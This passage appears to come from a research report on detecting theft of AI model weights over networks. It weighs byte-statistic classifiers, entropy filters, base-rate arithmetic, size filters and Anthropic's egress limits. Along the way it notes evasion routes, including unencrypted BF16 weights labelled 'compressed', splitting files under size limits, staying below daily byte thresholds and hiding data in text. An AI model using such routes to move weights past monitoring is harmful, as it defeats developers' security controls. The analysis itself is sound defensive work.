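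The smallest numbers are rough, because the formula assumes small deviations and chi-square is less reliable below 1,280 bytes. But the margin is large, since at a shortfall of 0.7 bits, a 512-byte fragment would raise chi-square by about 500, or 22 standard deviations.

Unencrypted weights in the first four formats would therefore be distinguishable from ciphertext at every fragment length used in the laboratory trials. HEDGE would label them "compressed", and a detector that looks for high entropy would miss them. For example, a rule that flags anything above 7.9 bits per byte would not flag a stolen BF16 model, which has 6.2 bits per byte.

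The last row is predicted, not measured. If the prediction is right, even NVFP4 weights would fail a chi-square test on a 2 KB fragment. It may be off because real weights don't follow a bell curve exactly, and methods that adjust the rounding could make the counts more even or less even.

### What averages and compressors miss

A file's average shortfall may come from a small part of it. Compression saves 4% on the NVFP4 copy of DeepSeek-R1, and nearly all of that saving comes from the scales, which make up a tenth of the file. If the shortfall were spread evenly, it would be about 0.35 bits per byte, and chi-square could detect it in a few hundred bytes from anywhere in the file. But if the file stores the scales separately, nine fragments in ten contain only the near-random weights.

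The GPTQ and AWQ figures could have a similar problem, because quantised models usually keep a few tensors at 16 bits, and these may account for part of the 9% to 15% saving. Tan and colleagues calculated entropy for each tensor but averaged it over the whole model. None of these averages shows how the shortfall varies within a file, which a defender who examines fragments needs to know.

Failure to compress is also much weaker evidence of randomness than passing a statistical test. The fast compressors LZ4 and Snappy only look for repeated strings, so they saved nothing on BF16 models, even though a third of each file is redundant. A detector that used either one to test for randomness would misclassify BF16 weights as random.

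Even Huffman coding misses some patterns. One is in the bytes that hold the sign and fraction of BF16 weights, which seem random in the ZipNN results because they compress to only 99.9% or 100% of their original size. On a bell curve, there are more small numbers than large ones between any two neighbouring powers of two, so low fractions are more common than high ones, and the lowest occurs about twice as often as the highest. This reduces the entropy by only about 0.03 bits per byte, which a Huffman code can't exploit because each code must be a whole number of bits long. A chi-square test on those bytes alone would detect the pattern after about 2,800 bytes.

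### What remains after lossless coding or encryption

Zhang and colleagues developed DFloat11, a format that compresses BF16 weights losslessly to about 11 bits each. It applies Huffman coding to the exponents and stores the signs and fractions unchanged in a separate array. According to Zhu and colleagues, if the weights follow a bell curve, coding the exponents as efficiently as possible would leave only 0.081 bits of redundancy per weight.

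A DFloat11 file is thus close to the smallest possible size, but most of it could still be distinguished from ciphertext. Nearly three quarters of the file is unchanged sign and fraction bytes. In an 8 KB fragment of these, the surplus of low fractions would raise chi-square by about 330, or 15 standard deviations. The coded exponents are probably somewhat biased too, since Huffman output usually is.

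Tan and colleagues used asymmetric numeral systems, a method that gets closer to the entropy limit because its codes don't have to be a whole number of bits long. They coded the whole weight, including the fraction, and came within 0.01 to 0.05 bits of the limit for most formats and 0.1 to 0.2 bits for BF16. It isn't known how much of the remaining redundancy would show up in byte counts. The closest comparison is xz, which uses similarly efficient arithmetic coding, and no method in the laboratory trials could tell 2 KB fragments of its output from ciphertext. Weights coded with asymmetric numeral systems would probably be about as hard to recognise.

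The compressed weights also need tables that record where each piece begins and how to decode it. For BF16 weights, the tables take up between 19 KB and 272 KB per layer, about 0.1% of the original size or less. Random sampling would rarely pick a fragment from such a table, but testing every fragment of a transfer could detect one, because the start positions it lists increase steadily.

Encryption removes all these patterns, whatever the original format, so the premise that weights look like ciphertext is true for encrypted weights. It is probably close to true after the best lossless coding, but it is false for the uncompressed BF16, FP8, INT8, GPTQ and AWQ files measured here.

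### The experiment that would settle the open cases

Neither the compression studies nor the classifier trials provide an error rate for fragments of weights. A direct experiment would be cheap because thousands of suitable models are free to download.

A study of whether tests can tell weight files from encrypted data would need the same models in BF16, FP8, INT8, GPTQ, AWQ, NVFP4, MXFP4 and several GGUF variants, as well as losslessly compressed and encrypted copies. Some models should use fewer than 4 bits per weight, since *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) reports intact benchmark scores at as little as 3.3 bits. The researchers would cut fragments of 512 bytes to 64 KB from random positions, record which tensor each came from, and run chi-square, HEDGE, EnCoD and a classifier that uses byte order on them. They should report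 the error rate for each kind of tensor, because parts that look random could go unnoticed in an average.

Anyone who trains a classifier on these fragments must keep related models together, either all in the training data or all in the test data. In the Hugging Face survey, Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuned variants of base models made up more than 99% of the storage they counted. Most weights in such a variant differ very little from those in the original, so a classifier trained on one variant could score well simply by recognising another.

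The test data should also include other numerical files, because otherwise the test can't show whether a detector recognises weights or just any list of 16-bit numbers. Hershcovitch and colleagues found that gradients and optimiser data, which are produced during training, compress even better than weights. Zhu and colleagues found clustered exponents in activations, the intermediate results of a model's calculations. A detector that recognises the alternating bytes of BF16 could therefore raise an alarm for any of these, and perhaps for scientific measurements in a similar format.

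## What happened when such tests met live traffic

Network operators have mostly used byte tests to separate readable traffic from data that looks random, accepting that compressed files would be grouped with ciphertext. This is easier than the task in the laboratory trials, and a few bytes per packet can be enough for it. The field studies also measured what a balanced laboratory dataset can't show, such as how much ordinary traffic looks random and how many exemptions a rule needs before people can tolerate it.

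### Entropy of the first packet

*Real-Time Detection of Encrypted Traffic based on Entropy Estimation* (Dorfinger, 2010) presents a filter that examines only the first packet of each connection. The filter estimates the entropy of the packet's contents and compares it with the value expected of random bytes, as Olivain and Goubault-Larrecq did for short samples. It drops connections that seem unencrypted and forwards the rest to a slower, more thorough classifier.

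*Entropy Estimation for Real-Time Encrypted Traffic Identification* (Dorfinger, Panholzer and John, 2011) tested the filter on encrypted traffic with known labels and on recordings from real networks. The filter recognised more than 94% of the encrypted traffic, which came from applications such as Skype and the file-sharing network eDonkey. It wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of connections that used unencrypted protocols for web pages, email and file transfer.

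These error rates are far lower than those in the laboratory trials, but the task was different. A web connection opens with a plain-text request, and email and file-transfer sessions open with text commands or greetings, so the filter classifies the connection before any compressed file arrives. The 99.9% accuracy on unencrypted traffic shows how well entropy separates text from ciphertext, but it is little evidence of how well entropy separates zip files or video from ciphertext.

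### Opaque packets on university networks

In *Clear and Present Data*, White, Krishnan and colleagues (2013) put compressed and encrypted packets into one class, which they called opaque. They wanted to speed up intrusion detection systems, which search packets for signatures of known attacks. Such a system rarely finds anything useful in an opaque packet, yet in their trial it spent about 30% more processing time on one than on a readable packet. They didn't need to tell compressed packets from encrypted ones, because the system did best to skip both.

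Entropy worked poorly for this purpose because White and colleagues wanted to examine as few bytes as possible. Eight bytes always have the same entropy estimate unless a value repeats, and eight randomly chosen text characters contain no repeat 74% of the time. Their preferred test looks at the byte values directly. It assumes that 85% of the bytes in readable traffic have values below 128, compared with 50% in random data. A low byte is then 0.85/0.5 = 1.7 times as likely in readable traffic as in random data, and a high byte is 0.15/0.5 = 0.3 times as likely. After $a$ low bytes and $b$ high bytes, the evidence that the packet is readable is

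$$\Lambda = 1.7^{a} \times 0.3^{b}$$

The test stops and labels the packet readable when $\Lambda$ reaches 199, or opaque when it falls to about 0.005. These limits correspond to a target error rate of 0.5% in each direction. Ten low bytes in a row are enough to label a packet readable, and five high bytes in a row are enough to label it opaque. If $\Lambda$ is still between the limits after 16 bytes, the test labels the packet based on those bytes.

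This shortcut uses only the highest bit of each byte. In a BF16 file, that bit is either the sign of a weight or the last bit of its exponent, and both are 1 about half the time, as in random data. The test would therefore usually label unencrypted BF16 weights opaque, although a chi-square test can easily tell them from ciphertext.

White and colleagues first sent files of known types over a local connection and checked how many packets received the expected label.

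| Type of file | Packets with the expected label |
|---|---|
| Text | 100.0% |
| Encrypted | 98.9% |
| Compressed | 97.8% |
| JPEG images | 94.4% |
| Executable programs | 34.5% |
| PDF documents | 13.5% |

The executable programs contained many zero bytes, which the test counts as a sign of text. PDF files often mix readable and compressed parts, which probably explains their low score.

The researchers then collected data from two large university campuses over several hours of a weekday, and kept more than 39 million packets from one and 24 million from the other. They took each packet's expected label from its protocol or, for web traffic, from the file type the sender declared. The test result matched this label for 95.1% of packets at the first campus and 96.0% at the second.

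Many of the disagreements were errors in the labels. About 95% of the mismatched TLS packets were among the first five in their connection, which are readable because the two ends are still setting up the encryption. A network operator could look at the contents of a third dataset, which covered 27 million packets from four weekday afternoon hours in a university computer science department. Many files declared as "plain text" were images or compressed bundles, including what appeared to be antivirus updates, so a decrypting proxy should check the declared file type against the contents before relying on it. Some connections on the port normally used for TLS contained readable account names and chat messages.

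The live trial ran for 24 hours on a major university's network, which carried 7.6 TB in that time and peaked at 1.2 Gbit/s. Two copies of Snort, an intrusion detection system, received the same traffic from four ports. The standard copy couldn't keep up and lost nearly 60% of the 98.9 billion packets. The other copy discarded opaque packets first, kept up with all the traffic and raised 58,297 alerts, against the standard copy's 25,081.

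The filter labelled 89% of the packets that carried data as opaque, and these packets held 86% of the bytes. White and colleagues had estimated from ports and protocols that only about 13% of the campus's traffic was encrypted. They suspected that compressed video made up much of the other opaque traffic.

Someone searching for stolen weights would have to examine the traffic this filter discards. An alarm on every opaque packet would have flagged nearly nine in ten packets on that network. White and colleagues expected a company network to carry a higher share of encrypted traffic than a campus network, but did not measure one.

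### China's national firewall

The largest known deployment of a randomness test was in the Great Firewall, the system that filters internet traffic between China and the rest of the world. In November 2021 it began blocking connections encrypted from the first byte, which lack the readable opening messages that TLS uses. Wu, Sippe and colleagues worked out the firewall's blocking rules by sending test data between computers in China and the United States and recording which connections failed (*How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*, 2023).

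The firewall identified encrypted traffic by elimination. It examined the first data packet the client sent, allowed the connection if the packet met any of at least five exemptions, and treated the rest as encrypted. One exemption covered packets with an uneven balance of ones and zeros, three covered packets with enough printable text, and a fifth covered packets that began like TLS or HTTP, the protocol for web pages.

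The balance rule exempted a packet if it averaged at most 3.4 or at least 4.6 bits set to 1 per byte. Random data average 4, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/n}$ for a packet of $n$ bytes. The limits are therefore three standard deviations from the mean at 50 bytes and six at 200, so the rule would hardly ever exempt a longer encrypted packet.

The firewall's rule also caught data that was not random. It blocked packets of one byte value repeated 100 times, which have a byte entropy of 0, if the value had four one bits and was not a printable character. The example BF16 file with a standard deviation of 0.02 would average about 4.4 one bits per byte, so this rule, like the test by White and colleagues, would group it with random data.

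To estimate the false-alarm rate, Wu and colleagues applied the inferred rules to a copy of the traffic at the University of Colorado Boulder. Between July and September 2022, they analysed 1.7 billion connections. The rules would have blocked 9.7 million of them (about 0.6%), or roughly 100,000 a day.

The researchers expected that network to carry little or no traffic of the kind the firewall was looking for, and the first six bytes of the flagged connections suggest they were right. Six random bytes can take 2.8 × 10¹⁴ values, so probably no two of 9.7 million fully encrypted connections would begin with the same six bytes. The flagged connections had only 442,928 different beginnings, and the most common one occurred 479,000 times. Most of the false alarms therefore seem to have come from ordinary protocols missing from the list of exemptions. Exempting the most common beginning would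 have removed about 5% of them.

Wu and colleagues also sent each of the 442,928 beginnings, followed by random data, through the real firewall. The firewall blocked all but one, and from that exception they learned of a further exemption for TLS. So the inferred rules were close to the real ones, at least for the traffic on that campus.

China limited the damage by applying the rules to only a small part of the internet. In a May 2022 scan, Wu and colleagues found that the blocking did not affect 98% of the 5.5 million addresses with clear results. The affected addresses mostly belonged to companies that rent out servers. Even at those addresses, the firewall blocked only about 26% of the connections that matched its rules, apparently chosen at random.

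The researchers suggest that the scope was narrow because the targeted traffic was rare, so with a false-alarm rate of 0.6% across all traffic, most of the blocked connections would have been harmless. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Wu said this blocking ended on 15 March 2023.

If the aim is only to tell whether a connection is encrypted, other clues work better than randomness. In *Encrypted Traffic Detection*, Doroud, Alaswad and Dressler compared three methods on about 29,000 connections, half of them encrypted, that they generated between one client and six rented cloud servers.

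A neural network that used randomness tests on the first five packets of each connection found 99.9% of the encrypted connections, but it also flagged about 3% of the unencrypted ones. A program that identifies protocols from the first four bytes in each direction made no errors, and neither did a second neural network that used only the sizes and timing of the first five packets. This was a controlled test with six protocols, and a live network would be harder for all three methods.

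### Entropy in ransomware detectors

Ransomware detectors face a similar problem on computers and storage systems. Ransomware reads files and overwrites them with ciphertext, so the entropy of the written data rises. According to De Gaspari and colleagues, nearly all proposed detectors that monitor program behaviour use the entropy of file writes as a key feature. But a detector that relied on entropy alone would also raise an alarm whenever a program wrote a zip archive or a compressed backup.

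Detectors therefore combine entropy with other signs. Ineza and colleagues cite UNVEIL, an early system that looks for bursts of file writes or renames together with a sudden rise in entropy. Each suspicious operation adds to a score, and the system stops the program when the score passes a threshold.

Adding features doesn't guarantee a low false-alarm rate. In *On the Generalizability of Machine Learning-based Ransomware Detection in Block Storage*, Reategui, Pletka and Diamantopoulos (2024) tested an earlier approach that combined average entropy with the amount of data read and written and the spread of disk addresses. On kinds of harmless activity that were missing from the training data, its false-alarm rate was 4.83% for bzip2 compression and, for two database programs, 39.44% for MySQL and 93.33% for PostgreSQL.

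Compression caused far fewer false alarms than databases did, possibly because databases, like ransomware, often read data and then overwrite it. A detector trained elsewhere could also raise false alarms at an AI developer, whose systems produce checkpoints and other large numerical files that the detector would never have seen.

Reategui and colleagues built a detector with 79 features, only 19 of which concern entropy. Most of the others describe which disk addresses a program uses and how much data it transfers at a time. Several entropy features record how the values are distributed, because an average can hide a mixture of ordinary and encrypted writes. The detector reduced false-alarm rates by up to 17.1% compared with the earlier approach, but the researchers stress that even a low rate can produce an unmanageable number of alerts across many storage systems.

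Reported error rates are much lower for more recent detectors, though mostly in tests by their designers. *DEFEAT* (2026) describes a system that joins related file operations into groups before classifying them. It reached 99.94% accuracy and wrongly flagged 0.53% of harmless groups, or about 270 of 51,048. The test data contained about ten times as many malicious groups as harmless ones, the reverse of normal conditions, so the accuracy mostly reflects how well the system recognises ransomware. The experiments also included only 46 runs of harmless software.

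*SHIELD* (2025), which describes another detector, tested it on ten harmless applications, including the compressor 7-Zip, the encryption program VeraCrypt, video editors and a file-sharing program. A test without such programs would be a poor guide to the false alarms a company should expect.

SE Labs' *Data Corruption Detection (Ransomware)* (2024) reports an independent test of a commercial detector built into NetApp storage systems. In June 2024, the detector had a 99% detection rate and raised no false alarms. When NetApp (2025) announced an award for the product, it specified that the 99% applied to attacks that encrypt whole files. The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but how much it shows depends on the number and variety of legitimate files in the test. A detector that raises no false alarms on 1,000 legitimate items could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as about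 0.3%.

Another test checks whether a file still follows the rules of its format. *Rhea* (2026) compares this with entropy and chi-square tests on text files, zip archives, Word documents and PDFs in which a simulator had encrypted scattered parts. The thresholds for the statistical tests were as sensitive as possible without false alarms on the clean files. The format checks detected the attacks better than either statistical test and were nearly perfect on every file type, even when the encrypted parts were sparse.

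### How much traffic a byte test can read

Byte tests on network traffic reveal nothing about the contents of a TLS connection unless a proxy decrypts it. Both large deployments were designed on that assumption. China's firewall exempted TLS from its randomness rule, and the university trial's copies of Snort did not search the encrypted data of established TLS connections for attacks.

The share of traffic under TLS varies between networks. It was about 45% of the packets that White and colleagues could label at one campus and 26% at the other. These figures are old. Video services probably sent much of the compressed data in the live trial unencrypted, but they generally use TLS today. *SoK* (2025), a review of methods for classifying network traffic, describes the growing use of encryption, particularly TLS 1.3, as a significant challenge for traditional methods.

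None of these studies measured how much traffic uses TLS today, or how many organisations decrypt it for inspection. Averages would be a poor guide to an AI developer's network, where a few systems may move most of the data. The developer can use its own records to find how much of its traffic uses TLS and how much of that it decrypts, and it should count bytes as well as connections. If a proxy decrypts 95 of 100 connections but the other five carry large backups, most of the outgoing data may be unreadable.

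In the BF16 example, a 512-byte fragment of the unencrypted file has a calculated average chi-square of about 6,700 on a byte test, far above the 255 expected of random bytes. TLS encryption lowers the average to 255, so the only correct label outside a decrypting proxy is "encrypted".

Classifiers for encrypted connections therefore rely on other information, such as packet sizes and timing, but they have weaknesses too. *SoK* reports 348 experiments that withheld individual features from leading classifiers to find out what the classifiers had learned, and it traces cases of overfitting to design oversights.

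## What the published error rates would mean on a developer's network

On a network that sends millions of legitimate files for every stolen one, a false-alarm rate of a few per cent produces more false alarms than anyone could check. The same rate looks low in a laboratory trial, where half of the fragments are encrypted. AI developers' real traffic figures aren't public, so the calculation below uses an invented network.

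### One theft in 3.65 billion transfers

The example rests on five assumptions:

- The network makes ten million outgoing transfers a day.
- At most one transfer a year is a theft of model weights.
- The detector tests one fragment of each transfer.
- The stolen file is encrypted, and every legitimate transfer is a compressed file.
- The error rates from the laboratory also hold on the network.

Ten million transfers a day add up to 3.65 billion a year, so the base rate is at most 1 in 3.65 billion. On 64 KB fragments, the HEDGE test by Casino and colleagues correctly labelled 93.6% of encrypted fragments and wrongly labelled 4.18% of compressed fragments as encrypted. If every "encrypted" label raised an alarm, the detector would produce 418,000 false alarms a day, or about 153 million a year. It would have a 93.6% chance of catching the one theft that year. The chance that a particular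 alarm is a theft is therefore 0.936 divided by 153 million, or about 1 in 163 million.

Bayes' rule expresses the same steps for any base rate $p$, detection rate $d$ and false-alarm rate $f$:

$$P(\text{theft}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{p\,d}{p\,d+(1-p)\,f}$$

When thefts are this rare, the probability of theft after an alarm is close to $p$ multiplied by $d/f$. For HEDGE, $d/f$ is about 22, so theft is about 22 times as likely after an alarm as before it. The alarm is informative, but theft is still very unlikely because $p$ is so small.

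| Detector and alarm rule | False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Chance that an alarm is a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEDGE, alarm on "encrypted" | 4.2% | 418,000 | 1 in 163 million |
| HEDGE, same rule, strict setting | 2.0% | 196,000 | 1 in 132 million |
| HEDGE, alarm on "compressed" | 6.4% | 636,000 | 1 in 242 million |
| EnCoD on 8 KB fragments, alarm on "encrypted" | 8% | 800,000 | 1 in 317 million |

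The strict setting halves the number of alarms but misses 46% of encrypted files, so each alarm is hardly more likely to be correct. The third row reverses the fourth assumption, so the stolen file is compressed and all legitimate transfers are encrypted. De Gaspari and colleagues report an overall accuracy of about 92% for EnCoD, and the table assumes that both kinds of error are equally common. If the false alarm rate is rounded to 6%, there would be 600,000 false alarms a day.

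*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) assumes that an analyst can check 12 alarms an hour. At that speed, 418,000 alarms a day would require about 1,450 analysts on every shift. In the paper's own example, a network that receives 2.5 TB a day, with a detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of packets, would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift.

Erbacher also found that researchers define "false alarm rate" in several incompatible ways, and some use the term for the share of attacks that a detector misses. Anyone who puts a published rate into Bayes' rule therefore has to check what it is a share of. HEDGE's published 2.09%, for example, is a share of all fragments, not just the compressed ones, and using it would halve the predicted number of alarms. Accuracy is an even worse guide, since a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.99999997%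 accurate on this network.

This problem has been familiar in computer security since Axelsson (2000) worked through a similar example in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. A small installation logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of all alarms would be real, and Axelsson expects that nobody would care about the alarms any more. He cites research on power stations, paper mills and ships suggesting that most operators stop trusting an alarm once half of its warnings are false.

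In Axelsson's example, one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion, so intrusions there are about 73,000 times as common as thefts are on the invented network. For half of HEDGE's alarms on that network to be real, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 3.9 billion, or roughly one false alarm a year.

### The same detector at three inspection points

The assumption that all legitimate transfers are compressed favors the classifiers, but it doesn't hold anywhere a developer could install one.

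Nearly everything on the link to the internet is encrypted. Help Net Security's *What Cloudflare’s 2025 internet review says about attacks, outages, and traffic shifts* reports that Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found that HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, accounted for over 95% of the requests it observed by the end of 2025. If 95% of the developer's transfers are encrypted and the rest are compressed, HEDGE would raise 8.9 million alarms a day. The chance that an alarm is a theft would be 1 in 3.5 billion, compared with 1 in 3.65 billion for a transfer picked at random. A better classifier wouldn't help, because nearly all the transfers HEDGE flags really are encrypted.

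A detector inside a decrypting proxy can examine the files themselves. Suppose that two million of the daily transfers are archives, images, video and other compressed data, that 100,000 are backups and other files that a program encrypted before sending, and that the detector never mislabels the remaining 7.9 million, which are mostly text. HEDGE would then wrongly flag about 84,000 compressed transfers and correctly flag about 94,000 encrypted ones, raising about 177,000 alarms a day. A perfect classifier would still raise 100,000, all for legitimate files except on the day of the theft. More accurate byte tests can therefore remove less than half of the alarms in this example. To remove the rest, the developer has to know which programs are supposed to send encrypted files.

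At a gateway that should pass only text, the detector only has to check that the traffic is valid text. The chance that even 64 random bytes form valid UTF-8, the usual encoding for text, is less than one in a million billion. False alarms would come mainly from legitimate exceptions, such as a compressed reply that the gateway failed to unpack first. The nearest field measurement comes from the first-packet filter by Dorfinger and colleagues, which had a detection rate of 94% and a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. At ten million transfers a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 10,000 false alarms a day.

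| Inspection point | Alarms a day | Chance that an alarm is a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the internet | 8.9 million | 1 in 3.5 billion |
| Decrypting proxy | 177,000 | 1 in 69 million |
| Text-only gateway | up to 10,000 | 1 in 3.9 million or better |

All three rows assume that the stolen weights cross the inspection point as an encrypted file. Text that carries hidden data would still pass the gateway's check.

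### What voting over many fragments can remove

A large transfer contains many fragments, so a detector could test several and use the majority result. If HEDGE's errors on compressed fragments were independent, a vote over 15 fragments would cut the false alarms from 418,000 a day to about one every two days.

The errors are unlikely to be independent, because both HEDGE and EnCoD made most of theirs on certain formats. Suppose that 4% of legitimate files are in a format whose fragments the detector labels "encrypted" 90% of the time, and that it mislabels only 0.6% of fragments from other files. The average error rate over single fragments is still 4.18%. A vote over 100 fragments would flag practically every file in the difficult format and none of the others, so voting would only reduce the false-alarm rate to 4%, and the developer would still get 400,000 alarms a day.

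Errors on ciphertext are different because they arise by chance, so an error on one fragment does not make errors on other fragments of the same file more likely. Voting therefore removes almost all of these errors. In the example, it raises the detection rate for an encrypted file from 93.6% to nearly 100%, but it does little to reduce false alarms, which are the larger problem.

Pooling statistics from all the fragments has the same limitation, because the detector still needs a baseline for what bias is normal in each format. A developer could set a separate threshold for each format, as in the ransomware study, or send difficult files to a program that decodes them.

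### How much testing a low false-alarm rate needs

If one false alarm a day is the most that the developer will accept, the detector can wrongly flag only one transfer in ten million, or 0.00001%. The published trials are far too small to show that any detector is this good. If the true false-alarm rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no false alarms in $n$ independent tests is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit at 95% confidence:

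$$f \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A detector that made no errors on 20,000 legitimate samples could still have a false-alarm rate of 0.015%, which would mean 1,500 false alarms a day. De Gaspari and colleagues used only 10,000 compressed fragments of each length in their retest, so even a perfect score would have shown only that the false-alarm rate was below 0.03%. HEDGE's own test data contained only about 15,000 fragments of 64 KB, and all 1,000 repetitions of the test drew from them.

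The detector would have to process 30 million legitimate transfers without a false alarm to show a rate as low as 0.00001%. The invented network produces that many in three days, so the developer could run the detector silently and count the alarms it would have raised. But three days wouldn't cover monthly backups or the release of a new model, and thousands of transfers by the same program don't count as independent tests. For a rate of one false alarm a year, the silent trial would have to last three years.

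The developer can't wait for real thefts to measure the detection rate, so staff would have to stage some. If the detector caught 30 out of 30 staged thefts, its true detection rate could still be as low as about 90%. The result would also hold only for the kinds of theft staff had thought of.

Such trials are uncommon even in published research on machine learning for security. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading conferences and found that more than half had, at least in part, tested their systems only in the laboratory. Of the 49 researchers behind those papers who replied to the reviewers' survey, 92% agreed that laboratory-only tests are common in security papers, and 77% said the same of the base-rate fallacy.

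### Why intrusion detection is a hard use for machine learning

Sommer and Paxson asked in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) why network operators rarely used machine learning to detect intrusions, although it worked well in other fields. One reason they gave is that errors do more harm in intrusion detection, where an analyst may spend hours on a false alarm, than in a shop whose software recommends the wrong book. They also pointed to how much normal traffic varies, the lack of good data for training and testing, and the difficulty of telling what an unusual event means for security.

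All of these problems affect a byte classifier used to search for stolen weights. An analyst can't tell from the "encrypted" label whether a file is a backup or a stolen model, and a new video format can suddenly change the false-alarm rate. Training data is even scarcer than in ordinary intrusion detection, because there is no collection of real weight thefts. *Machine Learning for Detecting Data Exfiltration* (2020), a review of the wider field, adds that traffic carrying stolen data resembles normal traffic.

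Sommer and Paxson recommended giving a machine-learning detector a narrow task that its designers understand well. *Detection of Malicious and Low Throughput Data Exfiltration Over the DNS Protocol* (2017) shows how much this can help. Its detector searches only for data hidden in lookups to DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. Its designers set the acceptable false-alarm rate at 2 in 100,000 during training. After two days of use, it wrongly flagged at most one new internet domain a day. These domains did exchange data through DNS, but they belonged to services that users had presumably installed on purpose, so an operator could add them to a list of exceptions.

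Classifying traffic at the text-only gateway is a similarly narrow task, but classifying it at a decrypting proxy that handles every kind of file is narrow only if something else first reduces the number of transfers to classify.

### Adding a size filter

The obvious way to reduce that number is to filter transfers by size, because a model with a trillion weights takes up about 500 GB even at 4 bits per weight. In *Flow length and size distributions in campus Internet traffic*, Jurkiewicz, Rzym and Boryło (2018) measured how rare large transfers are by recording four billion flows over 30 days in 2015 where a Polish university's network meets the internet. A flow in their study is a series of packets sent in one direction between the same two programs. The table applies their size distribution to the ten million daily transfers and then applies HEDGE's false-alarm rate of 4.18%.

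| Transfers examined | Number a day | False alarms a day with HEDGE |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000,000 | 418,000 |
| Over 64 KB | 206,000 | 8,600 |
| Over 1 MB | 38,300 | 1,600 |
| Over 128 MB | 820 | 34 |
| Over 1 GB | 20 | 0.8 |

The first row understates the errors, because 98% of the flows were no larger than 64 KB. HEDGE would have to classify most of them from much shorter fragments, where it makes many more errors. A developer could leave these flows out, since no single transfer of that size could contain a model.

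A size filter with a limit of 1 GB leaves about 20 transfers a day, which one analyst could check in under two hours at Erbacher's rate of 12 an hour. The chance that any one of them is a theft is about 1 in 7,300. The filter raises the chance that a flagged transfer is a theft by a factor of 500,000, compared with 22 for HEDGE. Used together, the filter and HEDGE leave about 300 false alarms a year, and the chance that an alarm is a theft rises to about 1 in 330.

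An AI developer probably sends many more large files than a university does, since it moves training data, backups and model checkpoints. The campus figures also count downloads, which made up most of the traffic. If the developer sent 10,000 files of over 1 GB a day, checking each day's files would take more than 800 hours of work. HEDGE would cut this to about 35 hours if all the files were compressed. The payload label is therefore more useful on a network with many large transfers, provided that few of them are encrypted.

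That condition may well fail, because large transfers are often backups, which companies commonly encrypt. If half of the 20 large transfers on the invented network were encrypted backups, HEDGE would flag about ten of them, so its label would only halve the number to investigate. Investigating only transfers labelled "encrypted" would also reduce the detection rate. *Machine Learning for Detecting Data Exfiltration* cites a figure of 32% for the share of data exfiltration that uses encryption. If that held for model weights, this rule would miss about two thirds of thefts, including unencrypted copies in common formats such as BF16, which are easy to tell from ciphertext.

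A thief can also get around a size limit on single transfers by sending a large file in several pieces, so the developer should add up the bytes that each machine sends over a day or longer. *Malicious Overtones* (2019) summarises a 2016 method that ranks machines by how many bytes they send out, how many connections they open and how many outside addresses they contact. The method reliably detected theft of more than 500 Mb a day. Even if "Mb" means megabytes rather than megabits, a thief who stayed below this amount would need more than five years to copy 1 TB. Egress limits use the same arithmetic, but they stop a transfer instead of only reporting it.

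### What a weak feature can add

Theft is so rare that the payload label can't serve as an alarm on its own, but it can still help when combined with other features, as De Gaspari and colleagues advise. By Bayes' rule, a label that multiplies the odds of theft by 22 helps a good deal once other evidence has raised those odds from one in billions to one in thousands. The label adds less if it repeats what the other evidence already shows. For example, when most large transfers are encrypted backups, a transfer's size already suggests that it is encrypted.

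If the detector raises an alarm only when a transfer is both large and labelled "encrypted", a wrong label hides a theft that size alone would have revealed. The developer can avoid this by using the label to decide which large transfers an analyst checks first. The label can also reveal unusual traffic, such as when a machine that normally sends compressed video starts sending large files that look encrypted.

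Adding a learned classifier can also fail to improve detection. *Passive Hybrid Network-Based Intrusion Detection System (Hybrid-NIDS) Combining Suricata and Random Forest* (2026) describes a system that combines a learned classifier with Suricata, a widely used program that searches traffic for known attack patterns. The classifier did well on benchmark data but raised almost no alarms on live traffic in the researchers' laboratory, so requiring both parts to agree gave no demonstrated advantage over Suricata alone. The researchers propose retraining the classifier on local traffic. An AI developer would likewise have to test a payload classifier on its own large transfers and compare the results with those of the size filter alone.

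## What AI developers do and propose instead

Stealing model weights over a network requires moving a very large file, and AI developers and security researchers have designed controls that rely on this. Developers also restrict who can open the weight files, and researchers have proposed checks on whether a model's answers are genuine. None of these measures depends on telling encrypted data from compressed data.

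### Anthropic's limits on outgoing bandwidth

Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls in May 2025. Many follow established practice at other companies, but Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) singles out its preliminary egress bandwidth controls as more unusual and experimental. These restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold the weights. When bandwidth use looks unusual, security systems can block the traffic, regardless of the type of data.

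Anthropic expects to lower the limits over time so that even a thief who has taken over much of its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out before someone noticed. It also sees the limits as a step towards keeping weights on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection.

Before staff can set a limit on outbound data, they have to find out which systems send it and why. Anthropic reports that this work improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. The work also gives analysts a list of expected transfers.

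In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists egress limits first among ten notable controls for weight security, and says they make the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. Several of the other nine act before data reaches the edge of the network, and those that protect a known file don't require anyone to identify it from its bytes. A second employee has to approve each request for access to weights, employees' devices run only approved software, and cloud policies prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter.

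Like a size filter, an encrypted-or-compressed classifier could help analysts decide which blocked transfers to check first, but it shouldn't exempt any traffic from the limit. Exempting compressed transfers, for example, would let out unencrypted BF16 weights, because HEDGE would label them "compressed".

Anthropic designed these protections mainly against criminals, corporate spies and other non-state attackers. They don't cover state programmes that specifically target the company, or insiders who can access the systems that process weights. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the company probably falls short even of this narrower standard. It points out that corporate spies would include any working for Google, Microsoft or Amazon.

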